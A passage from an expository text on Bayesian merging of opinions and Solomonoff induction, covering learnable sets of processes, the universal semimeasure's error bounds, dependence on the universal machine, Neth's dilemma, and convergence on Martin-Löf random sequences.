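The coins of fixed bias fail the test because any two of them are at distance 1. More generally, *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* shows that a set is learnable in the strong sense exactly when there is no uncountable collection of mutually singular processes that are each absolutely continuous with respect to some member of the set. An uncountable set can still pass the test. One example is the set of coins whose bias on toss n is 0.5 + c/n, for every c between −0.4 and 0.4. The coins with rational c come arbitrarily close to all the others, so a mixture of them merges strongly with every coin in the set. The fair coin alone would also work, since all these coins are absolutely continuous with respect to it.

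### Average KL divergence

Ryabko proves a similar result for a much weaker standard of accuracy. If some prior makes the expected average KL divergence go to zero for every process in a set, then so does some mixture of countably many members of the set. The proof again picks members that cover as much probability as possible, but separately for each history length, and then combines the results.

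Under this standard, the weights matter. In Ryabko's example, hypothesis k predicts k zeros followed by ones forever, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and the true process produces only zeros. After n zeros, only the hypotheses with k ≥ n remain. If the weights are proportional to 1/k², the total initial weight of the remaining hypotheses shrinks like 1/n, so the total log loss grows only like ln n. After 1,000 steps it is about 7.4, or 0.007 per step. If the weights are 2⁻ᵏ, that total weight halves with each further zero, so the forecaster keeps assigning probability ½ to the next symbol being zero, and the average loss stays near ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The choice of positive weights doesn't affect strong merging, because absolute continuity depends only on which events have probability zero, and those events are the same for any positive weights.

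Separability is also sufficient here if we measure closeness by the long-run average KL divergence. For instance, Markov processes with rational probabilities come arbitrarily close to every stationary process (one in which the probability of a pattern does not depend on when it occurs). Looking further back reduces uncertainty about the next observation only down to a limit, so a Markov process of high enough order has a small divergence per step. A mixture of these Markov processes therefore learns every stationary process in this average sense, though Ryabko notes that no forecaster can be accurate for all of them at every step.

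But separability is not necessary. One example is the set of all fixed sequences that have fewer than √n zeros among their first n observations, for every n. If one of them is the truth, predicting with any other eventually gives infinite log loss. Yet a forecaster who assigns probability 1/(n + 1) to a zero at step n predicts all of them well. Over the first n steps, the zeros add at most √n · ln(n + 1) to the total log loss and the ones add at most ln(n + 1), so after a million steps the average loss is below 0.014.

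Ryabko also gives a sufficient condition that uses only finite histories. Let Sₙ be the sum, over all histories of length n, of the largest probability that any process in the set gives each history. If Sₙ grows more slowly than exponentially, some prior learns the set on average. For the coins of fixed bias, Sₙ is at most n + 1. For example, S₂ = 2.5, because the largest probabilities are 1 for 00 and for 11 and ¼ for 01 and for 10. For the set of all fixed sequences, Sₙ is 2ⁿ, and no prior learns that set. But Sₙ is also 2ⁿ for the set of sequences that contain only zeros from some point on, which is countable and easily learned. No condition on finite histories alone can therefore be both necessary and sufficient.

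| Set of processes | Strong merging | Weak merging | Average KL divergence goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any countable set | yes | yes | yes |
| All coins of fixed bias | no | yes | yes |
| All Markov processes | no | yes | yes |
| All stationary processes | no | no | yes |
| All processes | no | no | no |

For some sets, even the best prior has an average loss that does not go to zero. One example is the set of all fixed binary sequences in which every second observation repeats the one before. The best prior treats the other observations as fair coin tosses, so its average loss is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35. According to *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, for any set and any prior ξ, some mixture of countably many members of the set does nearly as well as ξ. Whichever member generates the data, the mixture's total expected log loss over n steps exceeds that of ξ by at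 most 8 ln n plus a term that grows more slowly. After a million steps, 8 ln n is about 111, or 0.0001 per step. The excess can't always be bounded by a constant.

Ryabko sees these results as justifying the Bayesian approach, because if any forecaster can learn a set of processes, so can a Bayesian with a countable list of hypotheses. The guarantee also holds for every process in the set, whereas many results about Bayesian learning allow exceptions that have probability zero under the prior. But the proofs use a successful forecaster to select the hypotheses, so they don't provide a way to find the mixture without already having such a forecaster. They also assume that the true process belongs to the set, and mixtures can fail badly when it does not.

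### Are learnable sets large or small?

As Noguchi points out, a prior can merge strongly with only a small set of processes, by the topological standard that Belot used. A set is small in this sense if its complement is residual, and two processes are close if they give similar probabilities to finite histories. Dekel and Feinberg (2006) showed in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* that every measure gives probability one to some small set of sequences, and that most processes give that set probability zero. If a prior gives such a set probability one, absolute continuity requires every process it merges strongly with to do the same, which rules out most processes.

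The same topology is less informative for weak merging. Noguchi shows that the set of all processes that a countable family of rules eventually generates comes arbitrarily close to every process, and so does its complement. Whether a prior learns a process depends on the process's long-run behaviour, but this topology compares only the probabilities of finite histories, and we can change the long-run behaviour while hardly changing those probabilities. Noguchi therefore doubts that this topology is a suitable standard.

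The answer changes if we count two processes as close only when their next-step probabilities are close after every history. If we also allow a fixed forecasting error ε, the set that a prior learns contains a neighbourhood of some processes, so it is not small. However, the set of processes that stay within ε of a coin of fixed bias also contains such a neighbourhood, and that set hardly seems large. Another way to define a small set is shyness, which extends the idea of "having volume zero" to infinite-dimensional spaces. Noguchi proves that the learnable set is shy if the approximation has to hold on every sequence, but leaves open whether it is shy when exceptions of probability zero are allowed.

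Suppose we fix any prior and draw the true process at random, choosing each entry in its table independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Past data carry no information about the next entry, so each forecast is within 0.1 of the truth with probability at most 0.2. In the long run, the forecasts are almost certain to be off by more than 0.1 on at least 80% of steps, so even almost weak merging fails. Every learnable set therefore has probability zero under this draw. But Miller and Sanchirico, who drew priors at random in a similar way, note that infinite-dimensional spaces have no uniform distribution, so there is no neutral way to make the draw. If we instead draw a coin with a random fixed bias, the uniform prior over biases learns the true process with probability one. When the entries are independent, what follows one history gives no information about what follows another, so drawing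 them this way assumes the absence of the regularities that conditioning rules describe.

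## Solomonoff's guarantee for computable processes

A mixture that gives positive weight to every process on a countable list merges strongly with each of them. Solomonoff's prior uses a list that includes every computable measure. This is possible because some program calculates the probabilities of each computable measure, and there are only countably many programs. The list includes coins with rational biases, Markov processes with rational probabilities, and the digits of π. Under Solomonoff's prior, the forecaster's total expected error over the whole infinite sequence is also bounded, which strong merging alone does not guarantee.

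### Why the list includes defective hypotheses

No algorithm can compute a mixture of all computable measures and nothing else, though this is the obvious choice of prior. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why with an argument that Hilary Putnam used against Carnap in 1963. Suppose an algorithm could compute a prior ξ that dominates every computable measure. At each step, we compute ξ's forecast to within 0.01 and write down whichever bit looks less likely. That bit has probability at most 0.51 under ξ, so ξ gives the first n bits a probability of at most 0.51ⁿ. This procedure is an algorithm, so the measure that gives the resulting sequence probability 1 is computable. Dominance then requires ξ to give the first n bits at least some fixed positive probability for every n, which is impossible because 0.51ⁿ tends to zero.

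Solomonoff and Levin settled for a prior that an algorithm can approximate from below, which requires that an algorithm be able to list the hypotheses. An algorithm can list all programs, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can pick out the programs that define probability measures. Some programs stop producing output, and there is no general way to tell which, so the list has to include them.

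Suppose such a program runs on a machine that reads fair coin tosses and writes output bits one at a time, never erasing any. The program defines ν(x), the probability that the output begins with x. For example, suppose the machine copies its first toss, then copies all later tosses if the first was a one but writes nothing more if it was a zero. Then ν(0) = ½, but ν(00) and ν(01) are both zero. The probabilities of the two continuations of 0 add up to less than ν(0), so ν is a semimeasure and not a measure.

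We can approximate ν(x) from below by running the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of the inputs that have produced x so far, which gives a total that never decreases. Levin proved that an algorithm can list all the semimeasures with approximations of this kind, though with repetitions.

### Building the universal semimeasure

The universal semimeasure is the mixture

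M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all semimeasures ν on the list.

Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of its shortest description on a fixed universal machine. A universal machine can run any other machine's programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, makes this definition precise by taking K(ν) to be the complexity of ν's position on the list of hypotheses.

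No description is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. A hypothesis with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 100-bit description gets about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Solomonoff's own version feeds coin tosses to a universal machine and takes the probability that the output begins with x. The tosses produce any particular 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the weights don't have to be assigned separately. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, notes that the two versions agree up to a constant factor, which adds a constant to the bounds below.

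Running all programs in parallel gives increasingly accurate lower bounds on M(x). But we never know how far below M(x) a bound is, because a program that has not yet output x may still do so. No other algorithm can remove this uncertainty, because M dominates all computable measures, and Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, proves that no semimeasure computable to any desired accuracy does.

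The forecasts M(x1)/M(x) are harder still to approximate, because the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both rise, so their ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg shows that no algorithm can approximate the forecasts from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing ones until the approximation gave another one a probability above ½, then writing a zero, and repeating. Each run of ones would end, because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable, so M's probability for another one would approach 1. The whole sequence would also be computable, yet M would assign a probability above ½ to a one just before every zero, so its forecasts would never converge to the truth. An algorithm can still produce estimates that converge to the right forecast, but they need not improve at each step.

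### From dominance to a finite total error

Suppose a computable measure μ generates the data. Hutter (2000), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the derivation. It starts from dominance, which holds because μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)) in the mixture:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every finite history x.

Dividing and taking logarithms gives a limit on the log likelihood ratio after any n observations:

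ln(μ(hₙ)/M(hₙ)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

By the chain rule, the log ratio is a sum of one-step terms:

Σ ln(μ(xₜ | hₜ₋₁)/M(xₜ | hₜ₋₁)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2, summed over t = 1, …, n.

(If M gives the empty history less than 1, the sum is smaller still.) Given the past, the expected value of each term under μ is dₜ, the KL divergence between the two forecasts for step t. Taking expectations of both sides gives

E[d₁ + … + dₙ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

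The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the limit holds for the whole infinite sequence. Pinsker's inequality then turns it into a limit on the squared differences between the two probabilities of a one:

expected sum of squared errors ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2.

Every step with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 100 times the sum's upper bound.

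| K(μ) in bits | Total expected KL divergence, in nats (units of natural log loss) | Expected sum of squared errors | Expected number of steps with an error above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 347 |
| 100 | 69.3 | 34.7 | 3,470 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 347 | 34,700 |

All these figures are upper limits on expected values, so an unlucky sequence can exceed them. When K(μ) is 100, though, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of more than 34,700 steps with an error above 0.1 is at most one in ten. The 100-bit process starts with a very small weight, but the limits depend only on the logarithm of that weight.

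If the process is a single computable sequence, we can also bound the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the forecaster always guesses the bit that M makes more likely. Whenever a guess is wrong, M gave the actual bit a probability of at most ½, so M's probability for the history falls by at least half. With K(μ) = 100, that probability never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the forecaster makes at most 100 wrong guesses.

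For random processes, a finite sum of squared errors does not by itself determine how many extra wrong guesses the forecaster makes, because errors that shrink like 1/n have a finite sum of squares but an infinite sum. Hutter derived a separate limit for forecasters who guess each bit with the probability they assign to it. If someone who knows μ expects E wrong guesses, one who uses a normalized version of M expects at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is the total expected KL divergence. With H = 69.3 and E = 500,000, the limit is about 8,400 extra wrong guesses.

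### The bound does not say when the errors come

A forecaster who has done well for a million steps cannot conclude that the large errors are over. Suppose the true sequence consists of zeros before step N and ones from then on, where N is 10¹⁰⁰. This sequence has a short description, so the bound on total error is small. But M also gives a large weight to the simpler hypothesis of zeros forever, which agrees with the true sequence on the first N − 1 bits. The forecaster can therefore predict accurately for almost 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then make a large error at step N.

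The same competition affects forecasts when the true sequence is all zeros. The hypothesis that ones begin at step N takes only a constant number of bits more to describe than N does. It matches the sequence before step N, so the probability M gives to a one at step N is at least a constant times 2^(−K(N)). A typical hundred-digit number takes more than 300 bits to describe, while 10¹⁰⁰ takes far fewer. M's error is therefore much larger at step 10¹⁰⁰ than the number of zeros already seen would suggest. For any computable function that tends to zero, however slowly, the error exceeds it at infinitely many steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the convergence as both fast, because the total number of wrong guesses is small, and slow, because no such function bounds the remaining error.

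Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, wrongly infers from the finite total that the errors must decrease faster than 1/n. Li and Vitányi's standard textbook makes a similar claim about expected squared errors, which Hutter (2003) rejects because these errors need not decrease steadily. They could be large at steps 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 and tiny in between.

### What dominance adds to absolute continuity

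Dominance guarantees both strong merging and a finite expected sum of squared errors. Under absolute continuity alone, the sum is finite on almost every sequence, but its expected value can be infinite.

For example, suppose the true process is a fair coin, and let k be the number of the toss on which the first zero appears. The forecaster gives the right probabilities up to that toss, is off by 0.1 on each of the next 4ᵏ tosses, and is right from then on. With probability one a zero appears and the errors eventually stop, so absolute continuity holds. But k has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the expected number of errors is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ · 4ᵏ = 2ᵏ over all k, which is infinite.

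The finite total applies to forecasts of the next observation. It gives no rate for strong merging, as the earlier example of a possible switch to endless zeros showed.

### Strong merging when M is only a semimeasure

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem compares probability measures, so we cannot apply it directly to M, which is a semimeasure. One solution comes from Wyeth and Hutter, who prove that every semimeasure that gives the empty history probability 1 corresponds to exactly one probability measure on finite and infinite sequences together. The probability missing after a history x becomes the probability that the sequence ends at x.

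If we extend every hypothesis in M in this way (and rescale so that the total is 1), the result is an ordinary mixture. It still gives μ positive weight, and sequences drawn from μ never end. So μ is absolutely continuous with respect to the extended M, and strong merging follows. In particular, the probability M gives to the sequence ever ending tends to zero, with probability one under μ.

Another solution is to normalize the forecasts. If M gives a history probability 0.010 and its two continuations 0.002 and 0.006, the forecasts are 0.2 for a zero and 0.6 for a one, with 0.2 missing. Dividing by their sum gives 0.25 and 0.75. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that normalizing never lowers the probability of a history, so dominance still holds and the theorem applies. However, an algorithm can no longer approximate the probabilities of histories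 from below.

Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter think it can be read as complete ignorance about what comes next just as naturally as a chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for obtaining a universal prior, and asks why, if the sequence could end, we wouldn't encode that possibility in the bits. A mixture of only computable measures would avoid the problem and have the same kind of guarantee. Unlike M, this mixture can't be approximated from below by an algorithm, but Sterkenburg thinks this difference matters little because M's forecasts can't be either.

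### The choice of universal machine

The complexity K(μ) depends on the universal machine used to define it. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing machines raises K(μ) by at most the length of that program, a result called the invariance theorem. If the translation takes 1,000 bits, a process with K(μ) = 100 on one machine may have K(μ) = 1,100 on the other. In that case, the limit on total expected divergence rises from 69.3 to 762 nats, and the limit on the number of steps with an error above 0.1 rises from 3,470 to about 38,100.

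The constant depends on the two machines and not on the process, but it has no upper limit over all machines. For any process, we can choose a machine that makes the process's shortest description as long as we like. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones. But we could design a "gruesome" machine on which the second program is shorter, and the resulting prior might favour a one next. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's "grue", a colour word that applies to green things observed so far and to blue things otherwise.

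Solomonoff considers the freedom to choose a machine useful. Researchers who know something about the data can give short names to the concepts they expect to need, which lowers K(μ) and the expected error. Sterkenburg views this freedom less favourably because choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing the weights of the mixture, which leaves the problem of selecting a prior unsolved.

Sterkenburg also questions whether the guarantee supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The derivation requires only that μ have positive weight, so replacing 2^(−K(μ)) with any other positive weight w gives a bound of −ln w on total divergence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that some semimeasures even dominate everything on the list without being universal mixtures. Under Solomonoff's weights, simpler processes have smaller bounds, but which processes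 are simpler depends on the chosen machine.

The usual defence is that the choice of universal machine stops mattering as data accumulate. If a computable process generates the data, the priors from any two machines both merge with it, and therefore with each other. Even without assuming a computable process, each prior is one of the semimeasures in the other's mixture, so each gives the other positive weight. When extended to measures on finite and infinite sequences, the two priors are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and each assigns probability one to their eventual agreement. They can still disagree forever on some individual sequences.

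### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's prior, M, cannot be computed. Its defenders reply that we can use computable approximations, for example by limiting how long each program may run, and treat M as what Solomonoff called a "gold standard". Neth argues that this reply conflicts with their separate appeal to convergence, because computable approximations to M need not converge to one another.

Neth assumes that a usable approximation is a computable probability measure. Every such measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, by Putnam's argument. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then absolute continuity can fail between them. If it fails, at least one of them gives positive probability to polarization, by Nielsen and Stewart's result. This can happen if we apply the same approximation method to two machines, or two methods to the same machine.

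For example, suppose one forecaster is certain that the data come from a fair coin, and another gives weight ½ to the fair coin and ½ to endless zeros. After ten zeros, the second forecaster gives another zero a probability of 0.9995, while the first still gives it 0.5. If the zeros never stop, the two polarize, an outcome the second forecaster initially gave a probability of ½. Even priors this crude can count as approximations to M. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable forecaster, we can choose a universal machine and finite limits on the computation that make it count as one.

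Guaranteed convergence requires a prior that no person or computer can use. If defenders of Solomonoff induction use approximations instead, the influence of the choice of universal machine may never disappear.

One reply is to allow only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. These would all exclude some of the same computable sequences. Neth objects that excluding them is a substantive assumption about the world, of the kind Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid.

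Another reply is that M represents our real beliefs and the approximations only help us report them. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since the agent can presumably represent and act on only computable probabilities.

A more modest defence is to give up universality and keep the error bound. If an algorithm can list and compute a set of measures, it can also compute a mixture of them. For each process on the list, the mixture has the same kind of guarantee as M: the total expected divergence is at most −ln w, where w is the process's weight in the mixture. Two such mixtures that both include the true process will merge with it and with each other, whatever else they include. Lasting disagreement is therefore possible only if at least one of them leaves out the true process.

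The speed prior, a computable alternative to M that also penalizes long running times, offers a similar compromise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that one version merges almost weakly with every measure whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the history. If such a process generates the data, two forecasters whose priors have this property will make nearly the same short-range forecasts at almost all times. But this assumes that the process is easy to compute as well as computable.

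Neth accepts that the dilemma poses no new problem for people who already regard priors as expressions of personal assumptions. Huttegger and colleagues study computable priors from this viewpoint and give conditions on how close two of them must be at the start for their forecasts to merge. For machine learning practice, Sterkenburg concludes that without a reason to prefer one approximation, the advice to approximate M amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that any such reason would be an argument for particular assumptions about the data.

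## Convergence on individual sequences

Solomonoff's guarantee holds with probability one. Since a single sequence usually has probability zero, we cannot infer from this whether the forecasts converge on a particular sequence. A stronger theorem would guarantee convergence on every sequence in a specified set.

### Martin-Löf randomness

Zaffora Blando explains in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* that, under a fair coin, no sequence satisfies every law that holds with probability one. For any sequence ω, the law "the data are not exactly ω" holds with probability one, and ω violates it. This rules out a natural candidate, the set of typical sequences defined as those that satisfy every such law, because that set is empty.

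In 1966 Per Martin-Löf solved this problem by keeping only the laws that an algorithm can test. A test for a computable measure μ is a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃, …, where Uₙ has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. An algorithm must list finite histories whose continuations make up each set. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uₙ. For a fair coin, Uₙ might consist of the sequences with zeros at the first n odd-numbered steps. A sequence with zeros at all odd-numbered steps fails this test.

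A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every such test. There are countably many tests, and the set of sequences that fail a given test has probability zero, so the set of random sequences has probability one.

Levin found an equivalent criterion that uses the universal semimeasure M. A sequence is random for μ exactly when there is a constant c such that

M(hₙ) ≤ c · μ(hₙ) for every n,

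where hₙ is its first n observations. The sequence of all zeros is not random for a fair coin, because μ(hₙ) is 2⁻ⁿ while M(hₙ) stays above a positive constant.

Dominance bounds the ratio M(hₙ)/μ(hₙ) below by a positive number, and on a random sequence the ratio is also bounded above. If the ratio converged, M and μ would eventually give nearly the same probability to each observation that occurs, but a bounded ratio can oscillate forever. Hutter and Muchnik (2006) note in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that Li and Vitányi's textbook contains an erroneous proof of convergence on all random sequences.

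### A random sequence on which the forecasts fail

Hutter and Muchnik proved that for some universal semimeasure, the forecasts fail to converge on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. They start from any universal semimeasure M and build a sequence α one bit at a time. The nth bit is zero if M gives the history ending in that zero a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and one otherwise. If the bit is one, M gives more than 2⁻ⁿ to the history ending in zero. Since M gives at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ to the history before this step, less than 2⁻ⁿ is left for the history ending in one. So M(hₙ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ at every step, and α is random by Levin's criterion with c = 1.

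Next they define a hypothesis ν that forecasts α badly. If we read each sequence as a binary number between 0 and 1, ν spreads probability evenly over the numbers below α. Whenever the next bit of α is a zero, all the numbers that have a one there instead are larger than α, so ν is certain of the zero. To see how this works, suppose α were 0.4, which is 0.01100110… in binary (the real α is not computable):

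| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit of α | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability that ν gives this bit | 1 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 1 |

An algorithm can approximate ν from below. As the estimates of M rise, the rule for choosing bits can only raise the estimate of α, so more and more numbers are found to lie below α.

Finally, they mix the two, with weight 8/9 on ν and 1/9 on M. The mixture is universal because it contains M. Consider a step n where α has a zero followed by a one. All sequences that continue hₙ with a zero lie below α, so ν gives hₙ a probability of at least ½ · 2⁻ⁿ. This is at least half of what M gives it, so ν strongly influences the mixture's forecast. The mixture gives the zero a probability of at least 2/3, while the true probability is 1/2. Since α is random for a fair coin, this happens at about a quarter of all steps, so the errors do not become rare.

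In a second proof, Hutter and Muchnik show that if M converges on α, mixing in another hypothesis with arbitrarily small weight produces a universal semimeasure that does not. The proof does not establish which of the two semimeasures fails to converge.

The counterexample shows that passing every effective test of randomness isn't enough to ensure convergence. It doesn't contradict Solomonoff's guarantee, and we should not expect to produce α by tossing a coin. Hutter and Muchnik also show that large total errors are very improbable. The sum of the squared Hellinger distances exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by c or more with probability at most e^(−c/2). For a process with K(μ) = 100, taking c = 20 shows that the sum is above 89.3 with probability at most 0.00005.

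### A semimeasure that converges on every random sequence

Hutter and Muchnik also construct a semimeasure W whose forecasts converge to those of μ on every μ-random sequence, for every computable μ. Like M, W can be approximated from below by an algorithm. Unlike M, it uses a hypothesis's probabilities for histories of length n only if they add up to more than 1 − 1/n. Computable measures meet this condition at every length. Every defective hypothesis on the list fails it from some length on, because its total falls below 1 and never rises as n grows. The hypothesis ν, for example, has a total of α, which is less than 1, so W eventually drops it.

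W still dominates every computable measure, so it has the same kind of probability-one guarantee as M. But the proof requires weights that shrink much faster than M's. The hypothesis at position i on the list gets weight i⁻⁶ · 2⁻ⁱ, so the bound on total expected divergence is i ln 2 + 6 ln i. For i = 1,000 this is about 735, compared with about 14 plus a constant for M. W does not dominate all the semimeasures on the list, so it is not universal. Hutter and Muchnik could not establish how fast W's forecasts converge on individual random sequences.

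### Does every universal semimeasure fail?

Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some universal semimeasure converges on all random sequences. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, reports a largely negative answer that Tor Lattimore and Hutter published in 2015. For every universal mixture, meaning a weighted sum of all the semimeasures on the list, there is a sequence random for a fair coin on which the forecasts do not converge. The theorem concerns the forecasts for both possible next bits. A semimeasure's two forecasts can add up to less than one, so its forecast for the bit that occurs can be right while its forecast for the other bit is wrong.

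As stated, this theorem does not cover semimeasures that dominate everything on the list without being mixtures of this form.

Saarinen extends Hutter and Muchnik's result, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's arguments, from the fair coin to any computable measure whose next-step probabilities all stay between ε and 1 − ε for some ε > 0. Examples include a coin of bias 0.65 and a Markov process with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The sequence Saarinen constructs has a zero wherever M gives the history extended by that zero at most its true probability, and a one elsewhere. Some restriction on the measure is necessary, because if μ gives probability 1 to a single computable sequence, that sequence is the only random one, and M converges on it.

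### Vovk's theorem for computable priors

The situation is better for computable priors. Huttegger and colleagues build on a theorem that Vovk published in 1987. Let μ and ξ be computable measures that give every finite history positive probability. Vovk proved that a sequence that is random for μ is also random for ξ exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between the two measures' next-step forecasts have a finite sum along that sequence. This is the individual-sequence counterpart of the Kabanov–Liptser–Shiryaev criterion.

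The two drifting coins illustrate the theorem. For the fast coin and a fair coin, the sum is finite on every sequence, so the same sequences are random for both. For the slow coin and a fair coin, the sum is infinite, so no sequence is random for both.

A computable prior ξ that dominates μ therefore converges on every sequence that is random for μ. On such a sequence, M(hₙ) is at most a constant times μ(hₙ), which is at most a constant times ξ(hₙ). The sequence is then random for ξ too, by Levin's criterion, and the squared distances have a finite sum, by Vovk's theorem. M lacks this property because it is not computable. A forecaster who gives up universality and mixes only measures that an algorithm can list and compute converges on every sequence that is random for any measure in the mixture.

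### Randomness as merging with every close prior

Huttegger and colleagues prove that we can even define Martin-Löf randomness in terms of merging. Again all measures are computable and give every finite history positive probability. Call a prior ξ suitably close to μ if it meets their sufficient condition for absolute continuity, which is that the total expected KL divergence between the forecasts of μ and ξ is finite. Dominance is enough for this. Their theorem is:

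*A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if and only if, for every computable prior ξ that is suitably close to μ, the KL divergences between the next-step forecasts of μ and ξ have a finite sum along the sequence.*

The proof uses another of Levin's characterizations of randomness, which concerns functions that assign each sequence a nonnegative, possibly infinite score. A sequence is random exactly when its score is finite under every such function that an algorithm can approximate from below and whose expected value under μ is finite. If ξ is suitably close, the summed KL divergence is one of these functions, so it is finite on every random sequence.

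The converse starts with a sequence that is not random, so some score is infinite on it. Huttegger and colleagues break that score into small increments, each determined by the data so far, and construct a prior whose KL divergence at each step equals the increment. For example, if the true probability of a one is 0.5 and the increment is 0.0204, the prior can forecast 0.6. The prior is suitably close to μ because the score has a finite expected value, but its divergences on this sequence sum to infinity.

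The theorem has to cover all suitably close priors together. Akio Fujiwara had noted that Vovk's theorem, which compares a single pair of measures, fails if we replace squared Hellinger distance with KL divergence.

If we also require this total expected divergence to be computable, the same theorem characterizes Schnorr randomness, a weaker notion that uses only tests whose sets have computable probabilities. The result for Martin-Löf randomness extends to forecasts of any fixed number of observations, but Huttegger and colleagues do not know whether the full equivalence for Schnorr randomness does too. They also point out that nobody has identified, in terms of randomness, the exact set of sequences on which Solomonoff's forecasts converge. Their theorem does not settle this because it covers only computable priors.

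### Agreeing about which sequences are random

Zaffora Blando uses randomness to explain when two people with computable priors will come to agree. If every sequence that is random for the first person is also random for the second, the second person's opinions merge strongly with the first's, with probability one under the first person's prior. For Martin-Löf randomness, we can derive this from Vovk's theorem, which implies that the squared Hellinger distances have a finite sum on every sequence that is random for the first person. These sequences have probability one under that person's prior, so absolute continuity holds and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Zaffora Blando proves the same result for most other standard notions of randomness.

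This is a reply to Miller and Sanchirico, who saw no way to interpret absolute continuity except as eventual agreement. A sequence that is random under a prior satisfies every law that an algorithm can test and that the prior gives probability one, such as a particular long-run share of ones. Two people who agree on which sequences are random therefore expect the same overall regularities in the data, even if they disagree about the next observation. The priors still have to be compatible from the start. If one person is certain that a coin has bias 0.5 and another is certain that it has bias 0.6, no sequence is random for both, and their opinions polarize.

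### General predictors converge slowly

No computable prior dominates every computable measure, but we can still ask what happens as computable priors become more general. Miyabe (2025), in *Rate of Convergence of Computable Predictions*, calls ξ more general than ν if ξ dominates ν. Equivalently, there is a constant c such that, whatever process generates the data, the total expected KL divergence of ξ is at most c higher than that of ν. A property holds for all "sufficiently general" priors if, for some computable prior ν, every computable prior that dominates ν has the property.

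Miyabe proves that for each computable true process μ and all sufficiently general computable priors, the total expected KL divergence is finite, but its binary digits form a Martin-Löf random sequence. An algorithm can add up the expected errors step by step, but no algorithm can compute how close the running sum is to the total.

Miyabe's proof uses a prior that allows for a sudden change at any time. For each n, the prior gives some weight to a hypothesis that agrees with μ for n steps and then follows a single sequence that has probability zero under μ. Each of these weights is computable, but their sum s is random. The remaining weight, 1 − s, goes to μ, so the total divergence is ln(1/(1 − s)), which is also random. For any computable prior that dominates this one, the total divergence is the same random number plus another number that an algorithm can approximate from below, and such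 a sum is always random.

It follows that the errors vanish more slowly than any computable rate. Let dₙ be the expected divergence at step n, and suppose dₙ ≤ f(n) for every n, where f is a computable function that decreases to zero. The squares dₙ² after step N would then add up to at most f(N) times the total divergence, so an algorithm could compute the sum of all the squares to any accuracy. But a theorem of Kohtaro Tadaki implies that this sum is not computable. So for every computable f that decreases to zero, dₙ exceeds f(n) infinitely often. The same happens with M when the true sequence is all zeros, and Miyabe's theorem shows that replacing M with a sufficiently general computable prior does not prevent it.

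All sufficiently general priors also converge at essentially the same rate. For any two of them, the ratio of their expected divergences remaining after step n tends to a positive constant.

Convergence can be much faster with a narrow prior. If a forecaster gives weight ½ to a fair coin and ½ to endless zeros, and the coin is fair, the errors stop as soon as a one appears. The expected divergence remaining after n flips therefore shrinks almost as fast as 2⁻ⁿ. A forecaster whose prior covers many more processes has to give up any such computable guarantee about how soon the errors will be small.

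## When the process is not computable

Solomonoff's guarantee covers only computable processes, a countable subset of the uncountably many possible ones. If the true process is not computable, the forecaster may predict just as well or fail completely, depending on how fast the data provide information that no algorithm could have supplied.

### A coin with an incomputable bias

A number is incomputable if no algorithm can calculate it to any desired accuracy. One example is the number r whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program in a list of all computer programs eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts, so r is incomputable. A coin's bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is incomputable with probability one, because there are only countably many computable numbers.

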